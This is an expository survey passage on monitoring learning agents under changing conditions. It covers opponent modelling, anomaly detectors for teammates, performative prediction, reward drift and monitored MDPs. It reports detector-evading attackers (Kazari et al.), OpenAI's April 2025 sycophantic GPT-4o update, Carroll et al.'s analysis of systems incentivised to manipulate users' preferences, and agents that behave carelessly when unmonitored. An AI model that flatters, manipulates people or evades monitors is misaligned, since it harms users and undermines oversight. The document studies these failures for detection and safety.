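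Algorithms that *learn opponent models* estimate the opponent's policy from its behaviour, without starting from a list of possible policies, and build a new model when the old one stops working. Some store old models so they needn't relearn a strategy that comes back. These algorithms need a way to detect when the opponent changes strategy. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) argues for tracking the running error of the current model, because methods that monitor the reward work only where rewards arrive consistently, episode by episode.

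The last group uses *theory of mind*, in which A reasons about how B is reasoning about A. If B expects A to go, B will wait, so A should go, but B may have foreseen that too. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) names this potentially endless recursion as one of the two main difficulties of opponent modelling. The other is that the opponent's policy drifts while the agent is still collecting data on it. More elaborate reasoning doesn't solve the second problem. Of the seven theory-of-mind entries in the survey's table, five assume an opponent that doesn't adapt, and none is designed for abrupt change.

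How hard an opponent is to follow also depends on how one measures its changes. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) points out that an opponent that switches policy only once can look very changeable if one sums the variation in its policy over all episodes, yet is intuitively easy to deal with. The paper's algorithm restarts learning on a schedule of different lengths and adapts to both the total variation and the number of switches without knowing either in advance.

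### Keeping up with an improving opponent

Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017) ran an early test of whether agents could keep up with opponents that improved from round to round. For *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*, they built RoboSumo, a simulated contest in which two many-legged robots try to push each other out of a ring or onto the ground.

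The obvious way to keep up is *tracking*, which means continuing to train the policy on whatever has just happened. Al-Shedivat and colleagues compared it with *meta-learning*, in which training prepares the agent to adapt quickly. Their method looks for starting parameters θ and a step size α such that an update on data from one version of the opponent,

φ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ),

gives a policy φ that does well against the next version. Lᵢ is the loss against version i, and training scores φ by Lᵢ₊₁, so the agent learns to adjust to where the opponent is heading. In practice, the agent took three such steps each time.

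The researchers had trained the test opponents by self-play and saved each version. The agent and opponent started from version 700, and the opponent then moved to a later version each round. The agent had only three episodes per round to adapt, while the opponent had trained on 90 episodes for each new version. Across 100 repetitions of each contest, the meta-learning agents usually raised their win rates within about 100 episodes. Agents that used other methods often got worse as the rounds went on.

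The ranking depended on how much experience the agent got between changes. With more than about 50 episodes per round, the tracking agent learned to compete with these opponents too. The meta-learner performed about the same regardless of the number of episodes, because it was limited to three steps from a fixed starting point. A warehouse robot that meets a neighbour every minute gets far more experience to adapt from than one that meets it twice a day.

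These opponents followed a recorded sequence, so nothing the agent did could influence what they learned. In that respect they were more like a bearing wearing down than like robot B. Al-Shedivat and colleagues also ran a second test in which both sides adapted. They matched agents from a population of 1,050, removed the losers and duplicated the winners. After ten generations, the meta-learners dominated. All these agents received detailed rewards throughout the fight, and the researchers thought their method was unlikely to work if rewards were sparse.

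More recent work suggests that modelling an opponent can also help by steadying the learning. Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, had two agents compete for food on a small grid where each could see only its surroundings. One agent had an extra network that predicted where its opponent was heading. Where training succeeded, this agent earned 95% to 99.9% of what evenly matched players would each get, compared with 77% to 88% for an agent without the network on the sparser of two maps. Training sometimes collapsed without the network, but never with it. When the researchers blanked out the predictions after training, much of the advantage remained on the denser map, so the network had helped mainly by steadying the learning. The advantage disappeared against an opponent that chased the learner, because it had no hidden destination to infer.

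### What a detector sees

Suppose A's safety monitor learned its reference data when B waited 90% of the time. The operator then gives B priority and updates both robots, so that B goes 90% of the time and A always waits. Jams stop completely, but the monitor raises an alarm because B now usually does what it rarely did in the reference data. The monitor would raise the same alarm if B's brakes had failed and B could no longer stop at the crossing. A note from the operator that an update took place would distinguish the two cases, which A's record of B's movements can't do.

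A detector that examines robots one at a time can also miss a dangerous change. Suppose two robots pass each other with a gap of 25 centimetres, and each one's detector allows it to deviate up to 20 centimetres from its usual path. Over several months, both learn to cut the corner by 15 centimetres, which closes the gap and makes them collide, even though each has stayed within its allowed range. A monitor would catch this only if it measured the gap between the robots.

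If two sellers' pricing programs learn to keep prices high together, each seller's behaviour may look unremarkable. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes separate overseers, with no stake in the outcome, that watch group results such as prices and bids for suspiciously stable patterns. The usual detectors would miss these patterns because they look for departures from past behaviour.

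### Watching teammates for faults

Agents that work together can also monitor one another. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent a neural network that predicts its teammates' next actions from that agent's own observations. At each step, the detector divides the probability it assigned to the teammate's actual action by the probability it assigned to the most likely action, then takes the logarithm. It averages these values over time and raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold.

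For B at the crossing, the detector assigns probability 0.9 to "wait" and 0.1 to "go". Each "wait" scores log(0.9/0.9) = 0, and each "go" scores log(0.1/0.9) = −2.2. The old B averages −0.22 and the updated B averages −1.98, so a threshold of −1 would separate them clearly.

Kazari and colleagues tested the method on simulated teams in which an attacker took over one agent's actions or corrupted its observations. The AUROC, calculated by comparing whole episodes rather than single moments, ranged from 0.873 to 1 across four tasks. In one StarCraft battle with a team of ten and episodes of up to 150 steps, the method detected these attacks in under ten steps on average, with almost no false alarms.

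Kazari and colleagues also used knowledge of how the detector worked to train attackers to evade it. To avoid detection, most of these attackers had to behave so much like the original agent that they did less damage. The exception was in a food-gathering task, where an attacker did as much harm as the worst undisguised attack but was detected only about 20% of the time. They suggest this is because teammates can't judge each other's behaviour when their observations have little in common, and because a small deviation can ruin a task that needs very precise cooperation.

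The same team extended the method to continuous actions, such as motor forces, in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025). Their detector predicts a bell-shaped distribution over a teammate's next action and scores how far the actual action falls from the centre, scaled by the expected spread. If the predicted distribution is correct, the average score is −d/2 in every situation, where d is the number of action dimensions. The detector can therefore add up departures from this value across steps.

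Against the most damaging attack, the detector's AUROC was between 0.993 and 0.999 in four environments. Subtler attacks were much harder to catch. In Multiwalker, a walking task for five agents, an attack that slightly altered one agent's actions lowered the average team reward from −12.7 to −42.7, but the AUROC against it was only 0.674. That drop in reward was almost a third of the drop caused by the most damaging attack. These figures are less reassuring than the paper's conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection.

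Both detectors depend on teammates that have stopped learning. According to the 2023 paper, the predictors should be trained only once the policies "can be considered unchanged", and the 2025 experiments follow the same order. *BARD-MARL* (2026), which ranks traffic-signal agents by how suspicious their behaviour is, also starts from a policy that has finished training. The high scores therefore show that agents can spot a compromised member of a team that has stopped learning. If B were still learning, the predictions of its actions would be out of date after every update.

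### Detecting change while the agents learn

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to detect a change in the reward rule during learning. In their task, a "speaker" sees the colour of a target landmark and sends a message to a "listener", which has to move to that landmark. The two agents learned together for 40,000 episodes. Halfway through, the researchers changed which landmark earned the reward, and they ran detectors on the team's total reward per episode to try to identify the change.

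A detector that compared recent smoothed rewards with slightly older ones raised about 298 alarms before the change, or one every 67 episodes. Its first alarm after the change came about 104 episodes later, on average. An alarm that soon would be expected even if nothing had changed, so the short delay is not evidence that the detector responded to the change. Without smoothing, the detector detected the change in only one run out of three, more than 18,000 episodes late.

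Saberi Khomami and Vassileva's own detector looks for bursts of variability in the smoothed rewards. It took about 251 episodes to detect the change in the task, and had raised about 11 alarms before the change, or one every 1,900 episodes. The first alarm after the change came much sooner than chance would suggest, but there were only three runs and the delay varied widely between them. Some of the earlier alarms may also have been reactions to real changes in how the agents communicated. They count as false because the detector was meant to report changes in the task, and the rewards don't show which kind of change occurred.

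One way round this is to define in advance what each agent is supposed to do. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, treat monitoring as a series of bets against an agreed policy. After each action, the monitor multiplies its stake by

E = (probability of the action under a suspected deviation) / (probability under the agreed policy).

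If the agent follows the agreed policy, E averages 1 and the monitor's stake is not expected to grow. With n agents, raising an alarm when any stake reaches n/α keeps the probability of any false alarm to at most α, however long the monitoring lasts.

Suppose the agreement is that B goes 10% of the time, and the monitor tests whether B is going 20% of the time instead. The monitor's stake doubles each time B goes and is multiplied by 0.89 each time B waits. With two robots and α = 0.01, the alarm sounds when the stake reaches 200 times its original value, which takes roughly 120 crossings if B really goes 20% of the time. If B goes 15% of the time and the monitor tests for that rate, it takes about 430. Halving a small deviation therefore makes detection take about four times as long. Gauthier and colleagues found this pattern in simulated soccer and predator–prey games, even when the size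 of the deviation was unknown and the monitor spread its bets over several possible sizes.

They also offer a test that needs no agreed policy. It checks whether any player could have gained by acting differently, which is impossible on average in a Nash equilibrium. If A and B swapped roles at the crossing overnight, the test would correctly raise no alarm. It can also pool evidence from several players. In a small game with two weak deviations, the monitor normally raised an alarm only when one stake reached 20, but with pooling it could also do so when two stakes reached 10. In 300 runs, the pooled version was never slower than the unpooled one.

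Neither test fully handles neighbouring agents that learn. The first requires a fixed policy to compare against, and the second requires knowing what each player would have earned from the actions it didn't take. An equilibrium may also be dangerous to people nearby, because it means only that no robot can gain by changing its behaviour. The analysis of detection times assumes that the deviation stays constant, and Gauthier and colleagues leave open how learning agents would respond to being caught.

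### When predictions change what they predict

People and markets also adapt to the systems around them. Behdin and colleagues give the example of markets that respond to automated trading. A recommender can alter its users' tastes, and the matching system at the ride-hailing company Lyft moves the drivers it will later assign. Behdin and colleagues connect such changes to *performative prediction*, the study of predictions that influence their own targets. According to *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), Perdomo and colleagues formalised the idea in 2020.

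Let D(θ) be the distribution of outcomes that arises when people respond to a model with parameters θ. The model's *performative risk* is its expected loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], where z is drawn from D(θ).

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data its own use produces, so retraining on that data would leave it unchanged.

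Suppose a warehouse publishes a forecast θ of how many lorries will queue in the morning, and drivers who expect a long queue come later. The actual queue is 100 − θ/2. A forecast of 100 produces a queue of 50. If the warehouse then forecasts 50, the queue is 75, and if it forecasts 75, the queue is about 63. The swings halve each time, and the forecast settles at about 67, where it is correct. If drivers respond twice as strongly, the queue is 100 − θ. A forecast of 100 now produces a queue of 0, and a forecast of 0 produces a queue of 100, so retraining alternates between the two for ever and never reaches the stable forecast of 50.

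A detector monitoring the second queue would correctly report a change after every retraining. If the operator responded to each alarm by retraining, the retraining would cause the next alarm.

Accurate predictions can be just as misleading. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can be calibrated (its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies) and still have the highest possible performative risk. Suppose that when a supplier is forecast to fail with probability p, its customers react so that it does fail with probability p. Every forecast is then calibrated, but the expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. A forecast of 0 would have no error and would also save the supplier. A monitor that checked only calibration would still approve a forecast of one half, which would cause the supplier to fail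 half the time.

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* cites the example of the Black–Scholes–Merton formula for pricing options, which became true partly because it shaped how traders behaved. The paper objects to treating a stable point as the goal and calls instead for "continuous institutional engagement, not equilibrium-seeking". The lorry example somewhat supports this objection, because stability there means only that the forecast is correct, and 67 lorries may still be too many for the yard.

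Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic apply performative prediction to reinforcement learning (cited in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). The dynamics and reward depend on the deployed policy, so each new policy creates a new Markov decision process. A policy is stable if it is optimal in the process it creates.

An operator needs to know whether the system caused a change or whether it would have happened anyway. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the deployment of a model as a causal intervention on the people it makes predictions about. Ordinary records often aren't enough to identify the effect of that intervention. If the warehouse always computes its forecast from the weather and the day of the week, a short queue on a wet Monday could be due to the rain, the day or the forecast. The operator can test the forecast's effect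 by adding small random errors to the published version and checking whether the queue length changes with them.

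## When the reward changes or cannot be observed

When a neighbouring robot changes its policy, or drivers respond to a forecast, something in the warehouse moves differently, and a monitor can in principle record it. A change in the reward may not alter any movement. For example, the operator may decide on Monday that refrigerated goods must go first. The floor, the wheels and the other robots are the same as on Sunday, and a frozen policy still fetches the same bins in the same order, even though that order is now wrong.

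### The same data, a different right answer

Suppose the robot has two bins to fetch. The tinned food takes 60 seconds and the yoghurt takes 90, and the robot loses 0.05 points per bin for every second until that bin arrives. It loses 0.05 × (60 + 150) = 10.5 points if it fetches the tins first and 0.05 × (90 + 150) = 12 if it fetches the yoghurt first, so it should start with the tins. The operator then raises the deduction for refrigerated bins, which include the yoghurt, to 0.2 points a second. The robot now loses 0.05 × 60 + 0.2 × 150 = 33 points if it fetches the tins first and 0.2 × 90 + 0.05 × 150 = 25.5 if it fetches the yoghurt first. It should now start with the yoghurt, although the state and the effects of each action are the same.

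A detector that reads only states and actions can't see this change. The probability that a frozen policy π produces a given stretch of behaviour is

μ(s₀) π(a₀ | s₀) P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) π(a₁ | s₁) P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) …

where μ(s₀) is the probability of starting in state s₀. The reward R appears nowhere in the product. The detector's scores therefore have the same distribution before and after the change, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. More reference data or a better prediction model would make no difference.

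If the robot keeps learning, it will start to fetch the yoghurt first. A detector that scores prediction errors will still miss the change. A detector that checks for unusual routes will raise an alarm, but only when the robot switches to this correct order.

The new priority is real drift. Cossu and colleagues call the part of the input space that a drift affects its *influence zone*. Here the zone contains only the moments when a refrigerated bin and another bin are both waiting. On a quiet day the old policy may lose no reward, so even a supervisor who knows the new rule could watch for hours without seeing a mistake.

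The robot can also reuse more of its experience after a change of reward than after a change of dynamics. Run and Ding note that a reward switch requires an agent to reinterpret its feedback, whereas a change in the dynamics alters the evidence about what its actions do. After the floor is resurfaced, the stopping distances in last month's log are wrong. If the priority changes instead, the log still accurately records how the robot moves, and the robot can recalculate the points for every trip if somebody gives it the new rule.

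### Goals, proxies and people

Whether anyone can supply that rule depends on why the reward became outdated. The designers may have changed the goal, the proxy signal may no longer match it, or the people whose preferences define the goal may have changed.

Designers can change a goal for many reasons, including new regulations, updated safety constraints and capabilities added to a system already in use, as Behdin and colleagues mention. When a system balances several objectives, their relative importance can change too. Someone decides on each of these changes and can announce it, so the most likely failure is that the announcement reaches the shift managers but not the engineers who maintain the reward. If the engineers trained the policy with the reward deductions as an extra input, the operator could change the priority without retraining.

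A proxy reward can fail without warning. Suppose the robot earns its ten points when a scanner at the packing station reads a bin's label, and the warehouse installs a scanner that works from three metres away. If the robot is still learning, it may learn to collect the points by driving past the station instead of delivering the bin. Its recorded reward would then rise while fewer bins reached the packers. Many deployed systems learn from such proxies, including the code editor Cursor, which rewards its model when programmers accept a suggestion.

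### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI has documented a proxy failure in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The company trains the underlying model partly by reinforcement learning. The model answers prompts, and several reward signals score the answers on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the relative weights of the signals shape the model's behaviour.

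On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes, including some to how it handled memory and newer data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

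Before release, the update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and the safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

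The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward signal because they relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users rate flattery highly, a flattering model scores well in both training and the A/B tests. The ratings also captured only immediate reactions. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves over time.

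The release began on a Thursday, and by Sunday staff monitoring early usage and feedback had concluded that something was wrong. They changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Detecting the problem took around three days, in a product that 500 million people used each week. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and block releases over qualitative warnings even when the A/B tests looked good. The goal had not changed, since the company's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy.

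### Preferences that the agent can influence

People's goals may also change, and an agent that learns from their reactions may be the cause. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover this. Their *dynamic reward* process adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition probabilities become

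T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

so an action can change the person as well as the surroundings. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ, and two of them can score the same event differently.

In the paper's main example, a system chooses at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. In his natural state, Bob scores being left alone at +10 and being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further conspiracy theories at +100 and being left alone at −100. If the system then leaves him alone for a step, he returns to his natural state.

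Suppose the system maximises *real-time reward*, in which Bob scores each step according to his state at that moment. Over two steps, leaving him alone earns 20 points and showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert Bob and keep him converted. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly maximise real-time reward, because they count clicks as users make them. They also prove, for a simple class of these processes, that influencing a person is always optimal over a long enough planning horizon if the best average reward after influence exceeds the best available without it.

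A monitor of Bob's ratings would record one terrible score, then the best scores he had ever given. If it missed the terrible score, the manipulation would look like an improvement.

Adding θ to the state makes the dynamics formally stationary, but a designer still has to decide which version of Bob scores each step. If the initial Bob does, the system leaves him alone when he starts in his natural state. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one and pulls him back whenever he drifts away. Retraining on his latest preferences may not help, because by then he prefers to stay as he is. If the final Bob scores every step, manipulating him scores higher than leaving him alone even over a single step, with 100 points compared to 10. Carroll and colleagues liken this last objective to the usual way of training chatbots from human ratings, in which people judge an answer after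 reading it. The year before OpenAI's failed update, they suggested that sycophancy could be understood as a result of this objective.

A shorter planning horizon removes the incentive to convert Bob but can create others. For example, clickbait raises a user's engagement now but lowers their trust later, so the incentive to show it is strongest for a system that plans only one step ahead.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either permits undesirable influence in some situations or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious objective lets the system act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out every policy except doing nothing.

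Carroll and colleagues then retell the example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Many people would accept the trainer's influence and reject the conspiracy theories, but the two cases are mathematically identical, so no rule that uses only the numbers can permit one and forbid the other. The researchers grant that a fuller description might distinguish the cases, but doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant information in practice. The examples use invented values and assume that the system knows every reward function, so they prove that these failures are possible but don't show how common they are.

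By the paper's definition, a policy influences a person if θ develops differently under that policy than it would if the system did nothing. A recommender company could try to estimate the difference by comparing its users with a control group who receive no recommendations. The company would first have to decide what "doing nothing" means for a service that must display something, a difficulty Carroll and colleagues acknowledge.

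### Testing for a falling reward

Many systems still receive a reward signal after deployment. If the signal still reflects the goal, a drop in it is direct evidence that the system is performing worse. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) presents a test for such drops. The test applies to a frozen policy in an episodic task. It requires recorded rewards from normal episodes to compare against, but no model of the environment.

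Comparing average rewards before and after a suspected change gives noisy moments the same weight as steady ones, which can hide a fault. For example, a delivery might have two stages, an open aisle where the robot's reward varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a crowded crossing where it varies independently with a standard deviation of 10. If a fault lowers the reward by 1 point in each stage, the total falls by 2 points, but the total's standard deviation is about 10, so the fault is hard to see. If the operator instead divides each stage's reward by its variance before adding them, the sum falls by 1.01 and has a standard deviation of 1.005. The drop is then about one standard deviation instead of a fifth of one, which cuts the number of deliveries needed to detect it about 25-fold.

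Rewards at different moments are also correlated. If two steps share most of their noise, the second adds little information and the pair should count for little more than one step. The covariance matrix Σ records both the variance of each step and how each pair of steps varies together. With X as the list of rewards, the test calculates

s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

where 1 is a column of ones, and raises an alarm when s falls below a threshold. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight of noisy steps and avoids counting shared noise twice. Greenberg and Mannor prove that no test with the same false-alarm rate detects more faults, provided that the rewards follow a joint normal distribution and the fault lowers every step equally. Without the normal distribution, the test is still at least as powerful as comparing averages when it has many episodes to work with. It can also raise an alarm partway through an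 episode.

Repeating the test many times a day makes a false alarm more likely, so Greenberg and Mannor set the threshold by simulation. They draw whole episodes at random from the reference data, which preserves the correlations within each episode, and join them into a long run. They record the most alarming test result in that run, repeat the process many times, and choose the threshold that only 5% of the runs would cross.

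They tested the method on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, making a two-dimensional cheetah run and making a humanoid walk. The false alarm rate stayed close to the intended 5% per 30 or 50 episodes. One change increased the penalty for using motor force, which alters the reward but not the dynamics, so a detector that monitors only states and actions could not have detected it. The new tests detected it in every run, usually within a few episodes, whereas a comparison of averages failed to detect it in the pendulum task even when the penalty tripled. In some of the cheetah tests, the older methods did better with 100 steps of data than with ten full episodes of 1,000 steps, because the later steps were noisier and obscured the evidence.

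The weighting can also give misleading results. When Greenberg and Mannor lengthened the pendulum's pole, many rewards fell but the most heavily weighted ones rose slightly, so the basic weighted test failed. A combination of three tests, including the plain average, handled every change and always performed close to the best of the three. When they shortened the pole, the weighted tests raised alarms even though the average reward had risen. Greenberg and Mannor regard this as useful early warning, but an operator who wanted alarms only for poor performance would call it a false alarm.

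Even a correct alarm doesn't show that the policy is at fault. Once the operator enters the new refrigeration rule into the reward, the frozen policy's penalty for the tins and the yoghurt rises from 10.5 points to 33. A perfect policy would still be penalised 25.5 points, so 15 points of the increase come from stricter scoring and only 7.5 from fetching the bins in the wrong order. If nobody enters the rule, the recorded reward doesn't change and the test raises no alarm. The test would probably have missed the ChatGPT update too, if it had tracked the ratings of users who liked the new version.

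### When the agent can't see the reward

Suppose a supervisor inspects the robot's deliveries during the day, but nobody inspects them at night. If the robot crushes a crate of fruit at night, it does as much damage as it would during the day but receives no penalty. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen et al., 2024) formalises this situation. The environment produces a reward r at every step, but the agent sees only the output of a second process, the monitor, which is either a number or the symbol ⊥ if no reward was visible. The monitor has its own states (whether the supervisor is present), actions (calling the supervisor over) and rewards (such as a penalty for taking up the supervisor's time). The agent should maximise the total of the environment and monitor rewards, including those it never sees.

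An agent must not treat a missing reward as zero. Parisi and colleagues give an example with three locations in which the best route earns a total of 0. If the agent reads ⊥ as zero, penalties seem to disappear when it doesn't ask for monitoring, so it chooses a worse route that appears to earn 2. The warehouse robot could likewise learn to drive carelessly at night.

If the agent can repeatedly observe every reward under some circumstances, it can learn the optimal policy and apply it where nobody is watching. The robot could learn by day that crushed fruit is bad and handle crates gently at night. But if even one reward is never visible, no method can guarantee an optimal policy, because the agent's data are consistent with any value that reward might have. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, have the agent assume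 the lowest possible value. The agent then avoids the unmonitored action, even if it is the best one. If no supervisor ever visits the warehouse's loading dock, a robot that makes this assumption will stay away from the dock whenever it can, which is safe but unhelpful if the dock needs serving.

Pessimism alone would stop the agent from discovering rewards that are merely hard to see. The algorithm of Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternates between episodes that seek out unseen rewards and episodes that use what it has learned. They prove that the number of steps in which the agent follows poor policies has a limit proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. If a supervisor checks one delivery in twenty, the limit is twenty times as high as if the supervisor checked every delivery. In a small grid world where rewards were visible 5% of the time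 while the monitor was on, the algorithm found the best cautious policy, and it needed 30% fewer steps when the researchers told it how the monitor worked. It beat the previous best algorithm on 43 of 48 test problems and matched it on the rest.

These tests involved environments small enough for the agent to count its visits to every state. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, use function approximation instead, which lets an agent generalise from monitored states to similar unmonitored ones. Whether that is safe depends on whether the unmonitored states also have similar rewards.

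Kazemipour and colleagues also assume that the monitor is truthful, meaning that it may hide a reward but never misreports one. The scanner that reads labels from three metres away breaks this assumption, as do ratings that favour flattery. The theory also assumes that the rewards never change. The algorithm estimates each reward by averaging all observations of it, and its incentive to look again shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. After 10,000 inspected deliveries, that incentive is a hundredth of what it was after the first. If the operator then changes the priorities, the robot has little incentive to call the supervisor over, and it would need another 10,000 inspections to move its estimate halfway to the new value.

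## What counts as an anomaly when normal conditions change

A robot that rarely gets feedback from its supervisor depends on a monitor that tracks how it moves, and the monitor needs a definition of normal. Experimenters can easily create one by recording some healthy runs, breaking something, and labeling whatever follows as anomalous. In a working warehouse, the floor, the wheels and the other robots all change over time, so the operator has to decide which changes count as anomalies.

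In *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers had mostly avoided deciding what counts as an anomaly. They said that most work on the subject was really ordinary image or noise recognition, with the agent serving only as a source of data. One detector they criticised, from *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), examined the agent's observations one at a time, and its anomalies included added noise and observations from a different environment. Another study turned the images upside down. A standard vision model could probably detect all of these without any information about the agent's actions.

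Müller and colleagues named non-stationarity as a key challenge for the field and asked for anomalies that mean something in the environment, such as road workers or a traffic sign the agent has never seen. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) came closer to what they wanted, because it tested how quickly a detector noticed changed dynamics. But the four anomalies they describe from it are all sensor faults, and only one, noise that grows during the run, changes over time.

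### Normal and anomalous contexts

Müller and colleagues also offered a definition, built on the block contextual model, in which a hidden context fixes how the environment behaves. Let C be the set of all contexts. They divide it into two parts with nothing in common and nothing left over:

C_normal ∩ C_anomalous = ∅ and C_anomalous = C \ C_normal

The detector's task is to find a function p such that

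p(c) > p(c′) for every c in C_normal and every c′ in C_anomalous.

A detector with such a p would rank every normal context above every anomalous one, giving an AUROC of 1. In this version, the context determines the states and the transition probabilities but not the reward, so a new rule about refrigerated goods isn't an anomaly.

Although p is called a density, it can't literally measure how common a context is, because frequency doesn't determine whether a context is normal. A warehouse stocktake is normal even if it happens only one night a year, while a pallet left in aisle four shouldn't be there even if somebody leaves one most Tuesdays.

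Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in simulation in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. In CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole, the cart moves briefly into position and then stays there. Detectors that score by rarity gave this normal opening movement higher anomaly scores than the fault that came later. When the fault was a barely noticeable 1% change, their AUROCs fell as low as 0.23, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. So p has to rank contexts by whether they are acceptable, and frequency is only a rough guide to that.

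### Can data reveal the border?

The definition assumes that the normal and anomalous sets are separate. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that if normal and anomalous data can overlap, no method can learn to tell them apart in every case. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that separation alone isn't enough. The detector learns only from normal examples, and any finite number of them leaves gaps where an anomaly could lie.

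Anomaly detection becomes learnable if some minimum distance separates normal from anomalous data, or if the two do not overlap and either has a smooth enough density. A snapped axle probably meets the distance condition, because the robot's movements change abruptly. A wearing bearing does not, because it passes through every degree of wear between sound and ruined, leaving no gap at the border. These worst-case results apply to a detector that has to discover the border by itself. An engineer who knows when a bearing becomes unsafe can supply the border instead.

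### A bearing that wears on schedule

The definition also assumes that the normal set stays fixed, and knowing the safety limit isn't enough to correct for this. Suppose a new bearing has 0.02 millimetres of play (looseness), ordinary wear adds 0.01 millimetres a month, and the manufacturer recommends replacement at 0.5 millimetres. After 18 months the play is 0.2 millimetres, as expected. If another bearing reaches 0.2 millimetres after two months, something is wearing it down too fast. Both bearings are below the replacement limit, but the monitor should raise an alarm only about the newer one. A fixed set of contexts can't distinguish them by their play, because it either contains 0.2 millimetres or doesn't.

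Müller and colleagues chose a model in which contexts can drift, yet their normal set has no date on it. They do suggest that the degree of non-stationarity could itself be anomalous, which describes the newer bearing well. A normal set that depends on time could be

C_normal(h) = all values c with c ≤ m(h) + k and c < c_max

where h is the time in use since the bearing was fitted, m(h) is the expected play at that age, k is a tolerance and c_max is the replacement limit. With a tolerance of 0.05, the set allows up to 0.09 millimetres at two months and 0.25 at 18 months. The clock has to restart when a mechanic replaces the bearing, and the limit must not move with age.

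The expected play, m, also has to come from other bearings. Suppose engineers instead set m each month to this bearing's previous reading, and the bearing wears at four times the normal rate. Its play grows by 0.04 millimetres a month, which is always within the tolerance, so there is no alarm until it reaches the replacement limit after a year. A monitor that used the schedule would raise an alarm in the second month.

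Engineers could keep a fixed normal set by making age part of the context, so that a measurement of 0.2 millimetres at two months is judged separately from the same measurement at 18 months. They would then need reference data from bearings of every age, which the first robots off the production line can't provide. Many changes also don't follow a schedule. For example, an operator can't predict a new floor's grip from the robot's history, so they have to measure it and adjust the normal set by hand.

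### What the monitor can find out

The robot doesn't measure the play in its bearing directly, so the monitor has to infer the context from the robot's movements, as Sodhani and colleagues' encoder does. They confirmed that a neural network can learn to do this in their environments, but a monitor also has to recognise conditions that no training example covered, such as a failing brake.

A detector's performance depends heavily on which data it receives. Haider and colleagues also tested severe disturbances, such as a strong constant force on CartPole's pole. The policy was skilled enough to keep the pole in familiar positions, so detectors that received only the states did little better than guessing. The disturbance was visible in the actions the policy needed to keep the pole up. A detector that compared states with their nearest neighbours in the reference data had an AUROC of 0.49,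 which rose to 0.65 when it also received the actions. PEDM, which predicts the outcome of each action, reached 0.96.

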